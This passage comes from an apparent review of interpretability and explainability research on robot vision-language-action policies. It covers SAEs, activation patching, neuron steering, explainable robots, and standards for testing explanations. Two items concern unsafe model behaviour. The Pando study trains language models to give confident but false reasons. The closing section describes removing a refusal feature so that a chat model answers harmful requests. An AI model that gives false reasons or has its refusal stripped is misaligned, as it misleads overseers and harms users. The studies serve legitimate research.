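### Accurate reconstructions that broke the policy

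Grant and colleagues also tested their SAEs by running the robot on the reconstructed activations. The result depended heavily on whether the SAE reconstructed each of the 50 movement tokens separately or averaged them first and gave all 50 the same reconstruction.

In π0.5, the averaging SAE accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as an accurate reconstruction. But when the team replaced the original activations with the SAE's output, the average success rate on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. With separate reconstructions, it fell only to 81.3%.

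This is probably because the 50 tokens represent different moments of the coming movement. If the gripper should stay open for the first 30 and close for the last 20, their average describes neither part. The team had trained this SAE to reproduce averages, so its high accuracy was not evidence that it had kept the differences between tokens.

Averaging also ruined OpenVLA-OFT, but it made almost no difference to SmolVLA or GR00T, and X-VLA did better with it (80% against 51%). The effect also depended on how the team inserted the reconstruction. When they added only the SAE's edits to the original activations, averaging did not ruin OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T or X-VLA in the settings they tested. They report no such result for π0.5. This method is safer for making small changes, but it keeps everything the SAE failed to capture, so a working robot is no longer evidence that the features are complete.

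Small errors can also matter more in some policies than in others. The original OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 numbered steps, and a slight error can make it choose the wrong one. SAEs that accounted for 87 to 96% of the variation reduced its success to zero in every layer except the last. Researchers who reported only reconstruction accuracy would have missed all of these failures.

### Changing the words of an instruction

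Wulff and Cangelosi looked more closely at how language affects the action expert. In a study from October 2026, they took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and changed only the instruction. They used five kinds of change:

- a synonym for a noun or verb
- a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left"
- the name of an object that isn't in the scene
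- an empty instruction

They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 contributed to the effect, and checked some layers with exact activation patching. They measured the output as the error between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one.

The approximation worked very well for GR00T, where its correlation with exact patching was 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was only 0.089. The worst disagreements came from reversed directions, where the approximation gave almost no effect in several layers and exact patching gave a large one. The threshold in the small example causes the same kind of failure, and Wulff and Cangelosi suspect something like a threshold here too.

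Their findings for GR00T are therefore more reliable than those for π0.5. In GR00T, reversed directions had the largest effect, mainly in the early layers. Replacing an object's name with that of an absent object had about the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. Reversing a direction strongly affected GR00T's output but changed the overall pattern of its activations very little, so the size of a change in the activations is a poor guide to its importance.

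The approximate results suggest that π0.5 is more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, but establishing such fine distinctions requires exact patching. The exact results support the more general finding that changes in wording affect the early layers most.

The study doesn't settle the question in its title. Suppose an instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the model correctly predicts a movement to the right. Its error rises because the prediction is compared with a demonstration that still goes left. The error would also rise if the new word had confused the model. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their results show that the instruction influences the model's predictions, not that the model interprets it correctly. Because they used recorded moments, they also can't tell whether any of the changes would have made a robot fail.

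The study seems at first to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that vision dominates. Wulff and Cangelosi describe that finding as showing that the policies are "effectively vision-only". This is too strong for the success rates that Grant and colleagues report, which suggest that π0.5 needs language most when the scene doesn't reveal the task. An empty instruction reduced its success from 92.6% to 5.8% in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene, and from 86.4% to 56.6% in the suite of long tasks that Wulff and Cangelosi used.

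The two studies also use different measures, one tracking changes in the predicted movement and the other the success rate. A changed word can shift the movement slightly without making the robot fail, so one team can find sensitivity where the other finds no change in success. Both teams find that the name of the object has surprisingly little influence. Both results fit the idea, also supported by Chen, Hou and colleagues, that an instruction mostly selects a familiar task. If so, π0.5's behavior could change greatly when the instruction is removed and still depend little on which object the instruction names. The comparison is most reliable for π0.5, because the two teams tested different versions of GR00T.

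### Making a robot slower from the inside

If an account of a network's internals is correct, it should be possible to act on it. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this with speed and height. They studied the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

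Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of neuron *i* for the input *x*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The team translated each *w*<sub>i</sub> into the words it makes most probable. They picked groups of neurons whose words related to "slow", "fast", "low" or "high", and fixed those neurons' activations at a chosen value while the policy ran, without further training.

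In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved on average about 28% farther per step with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, although the effect varied widely between settings. The team also tested π0-FAST, another VLA, on a physical UR5 arm. They trained it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning this in the instructions. In ten attempts with each setting, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and its paths were lowest with the "low" neurons.

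The speed test was less direct because the team computed the movements that each setting would produce but had the arm carry out only the unsteered ones. Steering the "slow" neurons gave the slowest predicted movements, while "high" and "fast" made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest this may be because the model already treated its usual movements as high and fast.

Randomly chosen neurons had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering. So the team correctly predicted from the weights that certain neurons would lower the arm. Few other studies of VLAs have made such a specific prediction from a model's internals.

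A successful intervention of this kind still doesn't show what the neurons normally do. Forcing the "slow" neurons to unusually high values might slow the arm even if the policy never uses them to control its speed. Researchers could test whether it does by suppressing those neurons in situations where the robot normally slows down and seeing whether it speeds up.

### Explaining a whole policy

A full explanation would have to cover far more than a few directions and neurons. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The first step is already difficult because the obvious parts, such as neurons and layers, don't correspond neatly to functions.

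Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most popular alternative, but replacing a network's activations with an SAE's reconstructions can make the network perform much worse. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then did only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its computing power. Adding features reduces the reconstruction error but makes the result harder to understand. In the extreme case, an SAE would have one feature for every example and would simply list the examples. The features also depend on the data used to train the SAE, so they may not be the network's basic parts.

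A perfect list of a network's features would still leave out most of the explanation, because features describe the activations that go into and come out of a computation, while the weights determine how it is done. If we knew that one layer represents "soup" and a later one represents "reach left", we still wouldn't know how the network gets from the first to the second, or whether it would do the same in another kitchen.

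Researchers have come much closer with very small networks. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which is very different from how people do such sums. Nobody has a comparable account of a VLA with billions of weights.

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models and found features for 79 concepts. When they switched off single features, the success rate didn't change in 28 to 92% of cases, depending on the model. The network may store the same information in several places, or the feature may not matter for that task. For π0.5, they have good evidence that an early layer represents the chosen task and that the last layers hold a nearly finished movement. But their experiments couldn't explain how the unmodified network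 guided the arm to a block after someone had moved it.

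## Systems designed to explain themselves, and the cost in performance

Researchers who study a finished VLA have to work out what its parts do, and so far they have explained only fragments. Developers who make explanation a design goal can avoid some of this work by building the robot around a part that people can read from the start. The value of this approach depends on whether people then understand the robot better, and on how much worse, if at all, it does its job.

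### A robot that opens medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured performance and explanation separately on the same robot. They taught a two-armed Baxter robot to open medicine bottles with child-safety caps. This is hard to learn from video, because pushing a cap down while twisting it looks almost the same as only twisting it. People therefore wore a glove with 26 force sensors and opened three bottles a total of 64 times. One bottle had an ordinary cap (29 demonstrations), one needed a push and a twist (23), and one needed a pinch and a twist (12).

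The robot chose its actions with two models. One, called the haptic model, was a neural network that worked from touch. A gripper senses touch very differently from a hand. The glove produced 80 numbers at each moment, while the robot produced only four (the position of its gripper and three forces). The network learned to compress the human readings to eight numbers and to convert the robot's readings into the same eight-number form. It then used these eight numbers and the current action to predict what a person would do next.

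The other model was a grammar, which treated each demonstration as a sentence whose words were actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull. It learned which sequences of actions were possible and how common each continuation was. It kept track of everything the robot had done so far but received no information about touch.

A parser, a program that checks sequences against a grammar, combined the two. It chose the action

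$$a^*_{t+1} = \arg\max_{a_{t+1}} \; p(a_{t+1} \mid a_{0:t}, f_t, G)$$

where *a*<sub>0:t</sub> is the sequence of actions so far, *f*<sub>t</sub> the current forces and *G* the grammar. Suppose the grammar gives pushing a probability of 0.6 and pinching 0.4, while the haptic network gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying gives 0.12 for pushing and 0.32 for pinching, so the robot pinches. If the network favored an action that the grammar ruled out at that point, the product would be zero and the robot wouldn't do it.

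The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times. Three were familiar and two were new, one with an ordinary cap and one with a push-and-twist cap, which produced quite different forces. The combined system did best on all five. Overall, it was significantly better than the grammar alone (*p* = 0.0015) and the network alone (*p* < 0.001), which didn't differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.72).

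Although the two tied overall, the grammar was slightly better than the network on the familiar ordinary cap, and the network was better on the pinch cap, where touch matters most. On the new bottles, the grammar did about as well as on familiar bottles with the same kind of lock, but the network did much worse. This makes sense because the right order of actions doesn't change when a cap feels different.

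The new bottles didn't include a pinch cap, so the experiment didn't test generalization on the hardest lock. Edmonds and colleagues also programmed each basic action by hand. The grammar could reorder these actions but couldn't discover new ones.

### What the explanations did for people

The team then showed videos of the robot to 150 students in five groups of 30. Every student watched the same two attempts on one bottle, a success and a failure. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw a live diagram of the grammar's plan, and a third also saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased. A fourth saw both displays. The fifth watched the videos and then read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed, which the researchers had written from the robot's plan.

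The students rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle on a scale from 0 to 100. They then watched a new, successful attempt without any display and predicted the robot's next action at each step, choosing from eight options.

| Shown with the videos | Mean trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
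| Plan | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Plan and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The plan accounts for nearly all of the benefit, since adding the forces changed little. The forces alone didn't significantly improve trust or prediction. The text summary helped people predict what the robot would do (*p* = 0.036), but it did no better than video alone for trust, and Edmonds and colleagues conclude that summaries are not an effective way to gain trust.

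The evidence about prediction is also stronger than the evidence about trust, although trust is in the study's title. Five groups make ten pairs, so some differences would probably look significant by chance. A strict correction would require *p* to be below 0.005 for each pair. For prediction, the plan display (*p* = 0.004) and the combined display (*p* = 0.002) both meet this threshold when compared with video alone. No difference in trust meets it, since the smallest *p* value is 0.019. Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* goes further beyond the evidence than the study's title does, because the students never chose between robots.

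Students may have predicted the robot's actions better simply because the plan display named the actions they later had to choose from and showed their usual order. The text summary also named some of these actions. Students who had learned only the order would predict another attempt at the same bottle well, but might not be able to predict what the robot would do with a new kind of cap. The differences in trust are harder to interpret, because all the groups had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, and whether the extra trust was deserved is a separate question.

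Edmonds and colleagues call the plan a "mechanistic" explanation, a term from psychology for an account of the process that leads to a result. They don't mean mechanistic interpretability, since nobody examined the network's activations. They call the forces "functional" because they show the effects of actions. The force display showed the haptic network's inputs, but not how the network used them to choose an action. The displays therefore revealed least about why the robot acted when it opened the pinch cap, where it relied most on touch.

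The team mainly concludes that the parts of a system that most improve performance may not be the ones that most increase trust. The pinch cap supports this, because touch was important for opening it, yet the force display did little to increase the students' trust. *Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that users don't need explanations of physical skills, and that asking a robot exactly how it extends its arm would be pointless. That seems right for most people who live with a robot, but an engineer whose robot keeps failing to pinch a cap would want this kind of explanation.

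### Whether the readable part drives the action

The grammar helped choose every action the bottle robot took. If someone had edited the grammar to forbid pinching, the robot would have stopped pinching. Many later designs also produce something people can read, but it doesn't always help choose what the system does.

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) adds explanations to a robot without changing the software that controls it. The robot, a TIAGo that helps in a home, has a task planner and four skills: moving between rooms, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. Each of these five modules has its own explainer. For example, the explainer for navigation gives the robot's logs to a language model, and the one for asking for help uses a causal model to find what would have made a failed request succeed. When someone asks a question, a selector checks whether the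 plan or one of its steps failed. If so, it passes the question to the matching explainer. If not, a language model chooses the explainer.

The team staged 20 situations, such as a robot that couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. With three versions of each task and three wordings of the question, this gave 180 explanations. Three of the researchers judged them without knowing which system produced each one. They rated 93% of HEXAR's explanations as accurate, meaning they named the real cause and included nothing false. A single language model with the same information reached 66%. Running all five explainers and merging their answers reached 67%, and the errors were often due to the merged answer including a problem with the plan that didn't exist. HEXAR was also faster, averaging 1.7 seconds, compared with about 8 and 10 seconds for the other two methods.

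HEXAR's explainers don't influence what the robot does, so it would behave the same even if their explanations were false. They do have good information to draw on, because the robot follows an explicit list of skills and records which ones fail. A robot run by a single VLA keeps no such list. The test also favored the system somewhat and was easier than one with unanticipated faults, because the researchers created the faults themselves and had given the navigation explainer examples of the failures that logs can reveal.

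The pizza recommender is a decision tree trained on a small set of recipes, so people might be able to understand a recommendation by following the questions that led to it. The researchers instead explained it with LIME, a post-hoc method that ranks the ingredients by their importance to the recommendation, because they wanted to show that HEXAR can combine many techniques.

Another approach is to train the policy to describe its next step in words. The model by Wulff and colleagues produces a sentence and a movement as one sequence of tokens, and each token can depend only on those before it. The sentence can therefore influence the movement only if it comes first; otherwise, it is just a comment on a choice the model has already made. The team found that movements were very slightly more accurate when they came first, though one of the two error measures didn't change. They also acknowledge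 that nothing guarantees that the sentence matches the movement.

Generating a sentence before the action allows the sentence to influence the action but doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers can test for this influence by replacing the sentence and checking whether the robot acts differently. RT-H, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, does act differently. It generates a short phrase, such as "move arm left", and then the movement, and people can correct the robot by supplying a different phrase.

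Other results suggest that stated plans can improve a robot's performance without determining its actions. Zawalski and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write out its plan, its next movement and the positions of objects before it acted. This raised its success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks that required generalization. But *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that policies trained on such text could still outperform policies trained without it, even when they didn't generate the text while running. Part of the benefit evidently comes from learning to produce the text. Written plans could therefore improve a robot's performance even if it acts for reasons that don't appear in them.

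Concept bottlenecks are meant to rule this out. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network in two:

$$\hat{y} = g(f(x))$$

Here *f* turns the image *x* into scores for concepts that people have named, and *g* makes the decision from those scores alone. For a bottle robot, the concepts might be "gripper is on the cap" and "cap has a pinch lock". People can change a score and see how the decision changes. Koh and colleagues corrected wrong scores in models that graded knee X-rays and identified birds, which made the final answers more accurate. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on the X-rays and slightly less accurate on the birds.

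The bottleneck works only if no information bypasses it. The list of object positions in Singh and Kanjilal's robot policy isn't a bottleneck, because the policy still succeeded in familiar scenes without it. Information can also leak through the scores themselves. Suppose a model's score for "cap has a pinch lock" is 0.91 when the bottle stands on the left and 0.97 when it stands on the right. A reader would take both to mean yes, but *g* could use the difference to steer the arm, even though there is no concept for position. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop most of this leakage, but it would also remove the information about position, so the developers would have to add a concept for it or accept worse performance.

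### The questions people ask

A system can explain itself truthfully and still leave out what people want to know. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people, most of whom had little experience with robots. Participants watched short videos of robots doing housework or read reports of what a robot had done, wrote questions for the robot, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer each one. The table gives five of the twelve question categories.

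| Kind of question | Share | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot did, and how | 21.4% | A record of actions and objects |
| What it is able to do | 12.6% | A list or model of its abilities |
| Why it acted as it did | 9.8% | The process that chose the action |
| How it would handle problems | 6.1% | A prediction about a new situation |
| What it will do next | 4.3% | Its current plan |

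The bottle robot's plan display and the sentences by Wulff and colleagues mostly answer the last kind of question, which is among the least common. HEXAR covers more, because it has logs and can explain why a task failed. None of these systems gives general answers to questions about a robot's abilities. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that, to answer these questions, a robot needs either a fixed list of what it can do or a model that predicts which tasks it can manage.

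People rated questions about potential problems as the most important, with an average rating of 4.01. A typical question is what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. An explanation should help people make this kind of prediction. HEXAR's causal model comes closest to answering such questions, but only for requests for help, and it works backward from past attempts. People could answer some of them with a concept bottleneck by changing a concept and looking at the new decision. But they couldn't use it to predict what would happen after that decision, because this depends on the physical world as well as the policy.

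Why-questions, the focus of most research on explainable robots, had an average importance of only 3.58. This is only limited evidence against that focus, because the gap is less than half a point on a five-point scale and people rated only the questions they had thought of themselves. The researchers also categorized "how did you know" and "how did you decide" separately. Together with why-questions, these make up 21.6% of the total, and people rated "how did you know" significantly more important than "why".

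With a language model, a robot can easily give a fluent answer to any of these questions, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the robot's logs may make the answer up. A robot that can answer questions in every category may therefore explain less than one that displays only its plan.

### Putting a price on complexity

Developers who want a policy to be both successful and readable can put both aims into one formula. Oh (2025), in *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots*, a review that had not yet been through peer review, gives a common version:

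$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \lambda\, C(\pi)$$

The first term is the expected total reward, *C* measures how complex the policy *π* is, and *λ* sets how much reward the developers would give up for a simpler policy. Suppose a robot could use one of three decision trees, and *C* is the number of yes-or-no questions in the tree.

| Tree | Questions | Reward | Score, *λ* = 0 | Score, *λ* = 0.1 | Score, *λ* = 2 |
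|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 95 | 95 | 75 | −305 |
| Medium | 20 | 92 | 92 | 90 | 52 |
| Small | 3 | 70 | 70 | 69.7 | 64 |

If only reward counts, the large tree is best. The medium tree is best once the penalty per question, *λ*, exceeds about 0.017 points of reward (the 3 points it loses divided by the 180 questions it saves), and the small tree is best once *λ* exceeds about 1.3. The mathematics doesn't determine *λ*, which depends on who has to read the tree and what they need it for.

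If the medium tree also earned 95, it would beat the large one at any positive *λ*, and choosing the simpler tree would not reduce performance. The formula describes how to choose when there is a trade-off, but we can't use it to establish that a trade-off exists.

It also assumes that *C* measures what makes a policy hard to understand. Oh suggests using the model's depth, its number of parameters or the transparency of its decisions. Depth and number of parameters are easy to count but can mislead, since even a small decision tree is unreadable if it tests pixel values.

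The bottle robot's grammar is a real example of such a penalty. Edmonds and colleagues searched for the grammar *G* that was most probable given the demonstrations *X*. In logarithms, this means maximizing

$$\sum_{x_i \in X} \log p(x_i \mid G) \;-\; \alpha \lVert G \rVert$$

where the first part rewards a grammar that makes the demonstrations probable, ‖*G*‖ is its size and *α* is a constant. Without the penalty, a grammar could simply list all the demonstrated sequences. With it, the search favors shared patterns, which can also generate valid sequences that nobody demonstrated. So the penalty that made the grammar shorter may also have helped the robot, by discouraging memorization.

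### DARPA's chart and Rudin's objection

Many researchers nevertheless expected a trade-off between performance and explainability. When DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016, it illustrated the problem with a chart that placed deep learning at one end, with the best performance and the least explainability, and decision trees at the other. The programme aimed to develop methods that did well on both measures. It also influenced the work on medicine bottles, in which Edmonds and colleagues cite the programme's description to support their complaint that most methods focus on task performance.

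Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticized the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) because its axes had no units and it didn't come from any particular dataset. A fair comparison would apply the best current version of each method to the same data, not a decision tree algorithm from 1984 and a modern neural network.

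Her argument for expecting simple models to do well starts from the same underdetermination that makes it hard to tell from a success rate how a robot works. Researchers call the models that fit the data almost equally well the Rashomon set:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here *F* contains all the models considered, *L* is a model's error, *f*\* is the best model, and *ε* is the extra error we will accept. Rudin argues that if the set of models within *ε* of the best is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can understand. If a thousand policies would all put the soup in the basket, designers may be able to pick one they can read.

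Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The comparison shows that the courts gained no accuracy from the tool's secrecy, but because neither method is very accurate, it doesn't show that simple rules can match an excellent opaque model.

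Rudin also argues that readable models can become more accurate over time, because people notice the models' mistakes and improve the data. DARPA's programme ended up closer to this view than its chart suggests. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues wrote that training a system to produce explanations can also improve its performance, though not always.

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables in which each column already has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of offences. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once researchers have prepared it carefully. DARPA's chart is more accurate for camera images and sound, at least if the readable model has to work directly on the raw input. A short list of rules about pixels can't reliably find a tin of soup, for example. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts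 of a picture with examples learned in training. People can see which examples affected the result, but a network that is hard to read still computes how similar they are to the picture.

### What the measurements on robots show

A robot's inputs can be of either kind. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated robots to walk and run from readings of their joints and bodies, using policies that only multiplied each reading by a number and added up the results. These policies were competitive with neural networks on standard tasks, which fits Rudin's argument. But one of the simulated runners has 17 readings and six motor commands, so its policy has 102 multipliers, and few people could predict from them when the robot would fall.

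Oh reports an apparent loss from simplifying a policy for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. A small neural network reached the maximum reward of 500. Oh then trained a linear policy to imitate the network. Its fidelity was only 49%, which Oh interprets as a partial transfer of the network's strategy. But if fidelity means the share of matching actions, choosing at random would score about 50%, because there are only two actions. The policy's simplicity is unlikely to be the reason for the low score, since engineers have long balanced such poles with linear rules. It is more likely that the training didn't work. Oh doesn't report the linear policy's own reward, so the experiment can't show how much simplicity reduced performance.

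The evidence that explanations help is not always strong either. Wulff and colleagues found that producing a sentence with each movement reduced the average squared error from 0.0023 to 0.0020 when the model had first been trained on questions about robot scenes. Without that training, and with movements divided into tokens just as finely, the sentence didn't help. They also measured how closely the direction of predicted movements matched that of the demonstrated ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The best result was 0.16. The sentences may have improved a policy that was still poor, and the team didn't test whether any version could complete a task.

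Love and colleagues cite a clearer result from navigation. Gervet and colleagues (2023) had robots search for objects in six unfamiliar homes. A modular system, which built a map labelled with objects and used it to decide where to look, succeeded in 90% of attempts. A single network trained to turn camera images into movements succeeded in 77% of attempts in simulation but only 23% in the homes. People can inspect the map, so the more readable system also performed much better here. This was probably because the map kept differences between simulated and real images from affecting the rest of the system, not because people could read it.

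The bottle robot also did better with its readable part than without it. Edmonds and colleagues attribute its success with so few demonstrations mainly to the combination of models. A grammar is especially useful when demonstrations are scarce, because it supplies constraints that a network would need many more examples to learn. With hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, that advantage might shrink or disappear. The researchers compared the full system only with its own parts, so their results don't show how it would perform against a large network trained on the same task.

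In these examples, the main drawbacks of making a system readable were the extra labor and the narrower range of tasks the robot could attempt. Someone had to program the bottle robot's basic actions, write the captions for the talking policy and name the concepts in a bottleneck. This work is manageable for opening bottles, which requires only about eight actions, but it would be much harder for folding laundry, because there is no obvious list of the ways a shirt can crumple.

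## How to test whether an explanation is true

Whether developers build an explanation into a robot or researchers work one out afterwards, someone has to check that it is true. Performance is easier to check, because software can detect whether a robot has put the soup in the basket but not why its arm moved. If researchers couldn't tell true explanations from false ones, valuing explanation as highly as performance would mostly reward explanations that sound good.

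### Convincing explanations and true ones

Many people who use explanation methods check only whether the results are plausible. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of these methods. About 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 24% either hadn't checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

Expert knowledge is a poor test of an explanation if the network may not work the way an expert does. For example, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. An expert would have approved a heatmap that highlighted the horse and might well have dismissed the correct one, which highlighted the tag.

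Trust ratings don't show whether an explanation is true either. The students who rated the medicine-bottle robot couldn't check that it was using the plan on the screen, so they might have trusted it just as much if the plan had been fake. An explanation can also fit the evidence and still be wrong. Many of the failures on LIBERO-PRO could be explained by the robot memorising where the soup was, but they could also be explained by a policy that follows whatever object it finds near the usual place.

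A model's stated reasons may be true or false, and readers can't tell which from the wording. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained some language models to give the real reasons for their decisions and others to give confident but false ones. They then had another AI system predict the models' decisions. True reasons raised that system's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. With false reasons, its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 75.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

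An explanation can be true and still be useless. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger, this may be true, but she can't act on it. Truth is only one of the things people need from an explanation, but it is the hardest to check by asking them.

### Three standards and one claim about a robot

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that claims about how a model works should meet three ordinary scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it is wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on somewhat different data. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in cases nobody has observed.

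We can apply these standards to the claim that a policy moves to remembered coordinates. To test it, we need a more precise version, which is that when someone tells the arm to pick up an object, the arm goes to where that object was in training, whatever the cameras show.

This claim would be refuted if the arm reached for the object's new position after someone moved the object and gave the ordinary instruction. Grant and colleagues observed this on their physical arm when they injected no activations, so the claim in this simple form is false for that policy. Their injection experiment couldn't have refuted it, because a policy that looks for objects would also have replayed the recorded movement.

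A supporter could make a weaker claim instead, such as that the arm returns to the old place only if the object has moved more than 20 centimetres. This is legitimate if some observation could refute the new claim, such as the arm following an object moved 30 centimetres. If the supporter changes the distance after every failed test, no test can refute the claim.

Researchers can also look for a refutation inside the network. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes such experiments on the VLAs π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. Each scene contained two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right. The researchers copied activations from one run into another and calculated where the arm would go. The two runs differed in the instruction, in the layout (with the objects swapped), or in both. The table shows what should happen to the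 arm's target, depending on what information the copied activations contain.

| Difference between the runs | Layout copied | Named object copied | Target's location copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and layout | Changes | Changes | Stays |
| Instruction only | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Layout only | Changes | Stays | Changes |

When both the instruction and the layout differ, the two requested objects occupy the same place, so copying only the location changes nothing. The researchers measured the effect of copying as

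$$E = \frac{(p - a)\cdot(b - a)}{|b - a|^2}$$

where *a* is the arm's original path, *b* its path when someone asks for the other object in the same scene, and *p* its path after the copying, each written as a list of positions. If copying shifts the path three-quarters of the way toward the other object's, *E* is 0.75.

The action expert in each VLA reads from the vision-language network at many layers. When the researchers copied what it read, *E* was at most 0.022 if both the instruction and the layout differed. If only one differed, the effects were much larger and came mostly from a narrow band of layers. This matches the pattern in the last column, so the action expert receives something like the target's location.

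The case where only the layout differed most directly tests whether the policy remembers coordinates. Both runs had the same instruction, so a policy that relied on memory would have had the same target in both, and copying activations from one run to the other should have had no effect. But in π0.5 and MolmoAct2, copying the early image activations from the more important camera moved the path almost all the way to the other object. In these scenes, the policies evidently worked out the location from the camera images. The claim is right that the later activations hold something like coordinates, but wrong that the policy remembers them.

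This evidence is limited because the study used 13 pairs of objects, only two positions, and only the first moment of each attempt. The researchers also built their own scenes, so a version of π0.5 trained further on LIBERO, where objects hardly move, might still depend more on memory.

To test whether the claim is reproducible, researchers could retrain the policy on the same demonstrations with a different random seed. If the second policy followed moved objects and the first didn't, the claim would describe one training run and not the training method. They could also check whether the result holds when they measure the same thing in another way. Grant and colleagues' injection result for GR00T fails this check because it depended heavily on how they measured the arm's movement.

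Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. When Wulff and Cangelosi tested GR00T with reversed directions, the reversal strongly affected its output but barely changed the overall pattern of its activations. A claim that a network "responds strongly" to directions therefore has to specify which measurement should be high.

Reproducing a result also doesn't help researchers choose between explanations that both predict it. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose one neuron causes this choice, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which wouldn't. Both explanations will fit however often researchers repeat the test on similar sentences. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could distinguish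 between the two explanations.

An explanation also needs to predict what will happen in new cases. For example, researchers could write down where a robot's gripper will close in 50 new scenes before running any of them. If the robot has memorised where the soup was, the gripper should still close at the old spot after someone moves the soup 30 centimetres to the right. If it closes 28 centimetres to the right instead, that explanation has failed. The most useful scenes are those where rival explanations make different predictions, as when the soup and the milk trade places and then shift slightly.

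Lee and colleagues rated four kinds of method against the three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of them meets all three criteria. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they leave out activation patching, which is probably more falsifiable than anything in the table.

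### Features that don't transfer

Most of Lee and colleagues' evidence against current methods concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Changing one SAE feature often affects several behaviours. The same change may work on some inputs and fail on similar ones. Several features can also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause. Lee and colleagues also mention successes, including a project named Sieve that used SAE features to improve how a model wrote code involving regular expressions, a notation for text patterns.

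Their clearest example of a failure is about refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had found a single direction in the activations that largely controls this:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs with identical settings on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. One learned from the model's activations on web text, and the other from its activations on chat conversations.

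In the original experiment, the SAE trained on chats learned a fairly clean refusal feature, but the SAE trained on web text did not. Lee and colleagues describe the result a little differently, as a refusal feature from chat data that failed to generalise to web text. The closest feature in the web-text SAE seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb". More than 32 features from that SAE were needed to reconstruct the refusal direction better than the single chat feature did. Removing the chat feature was also more effective at getting the model to answer harmful requests than removing the closest web-text feature.

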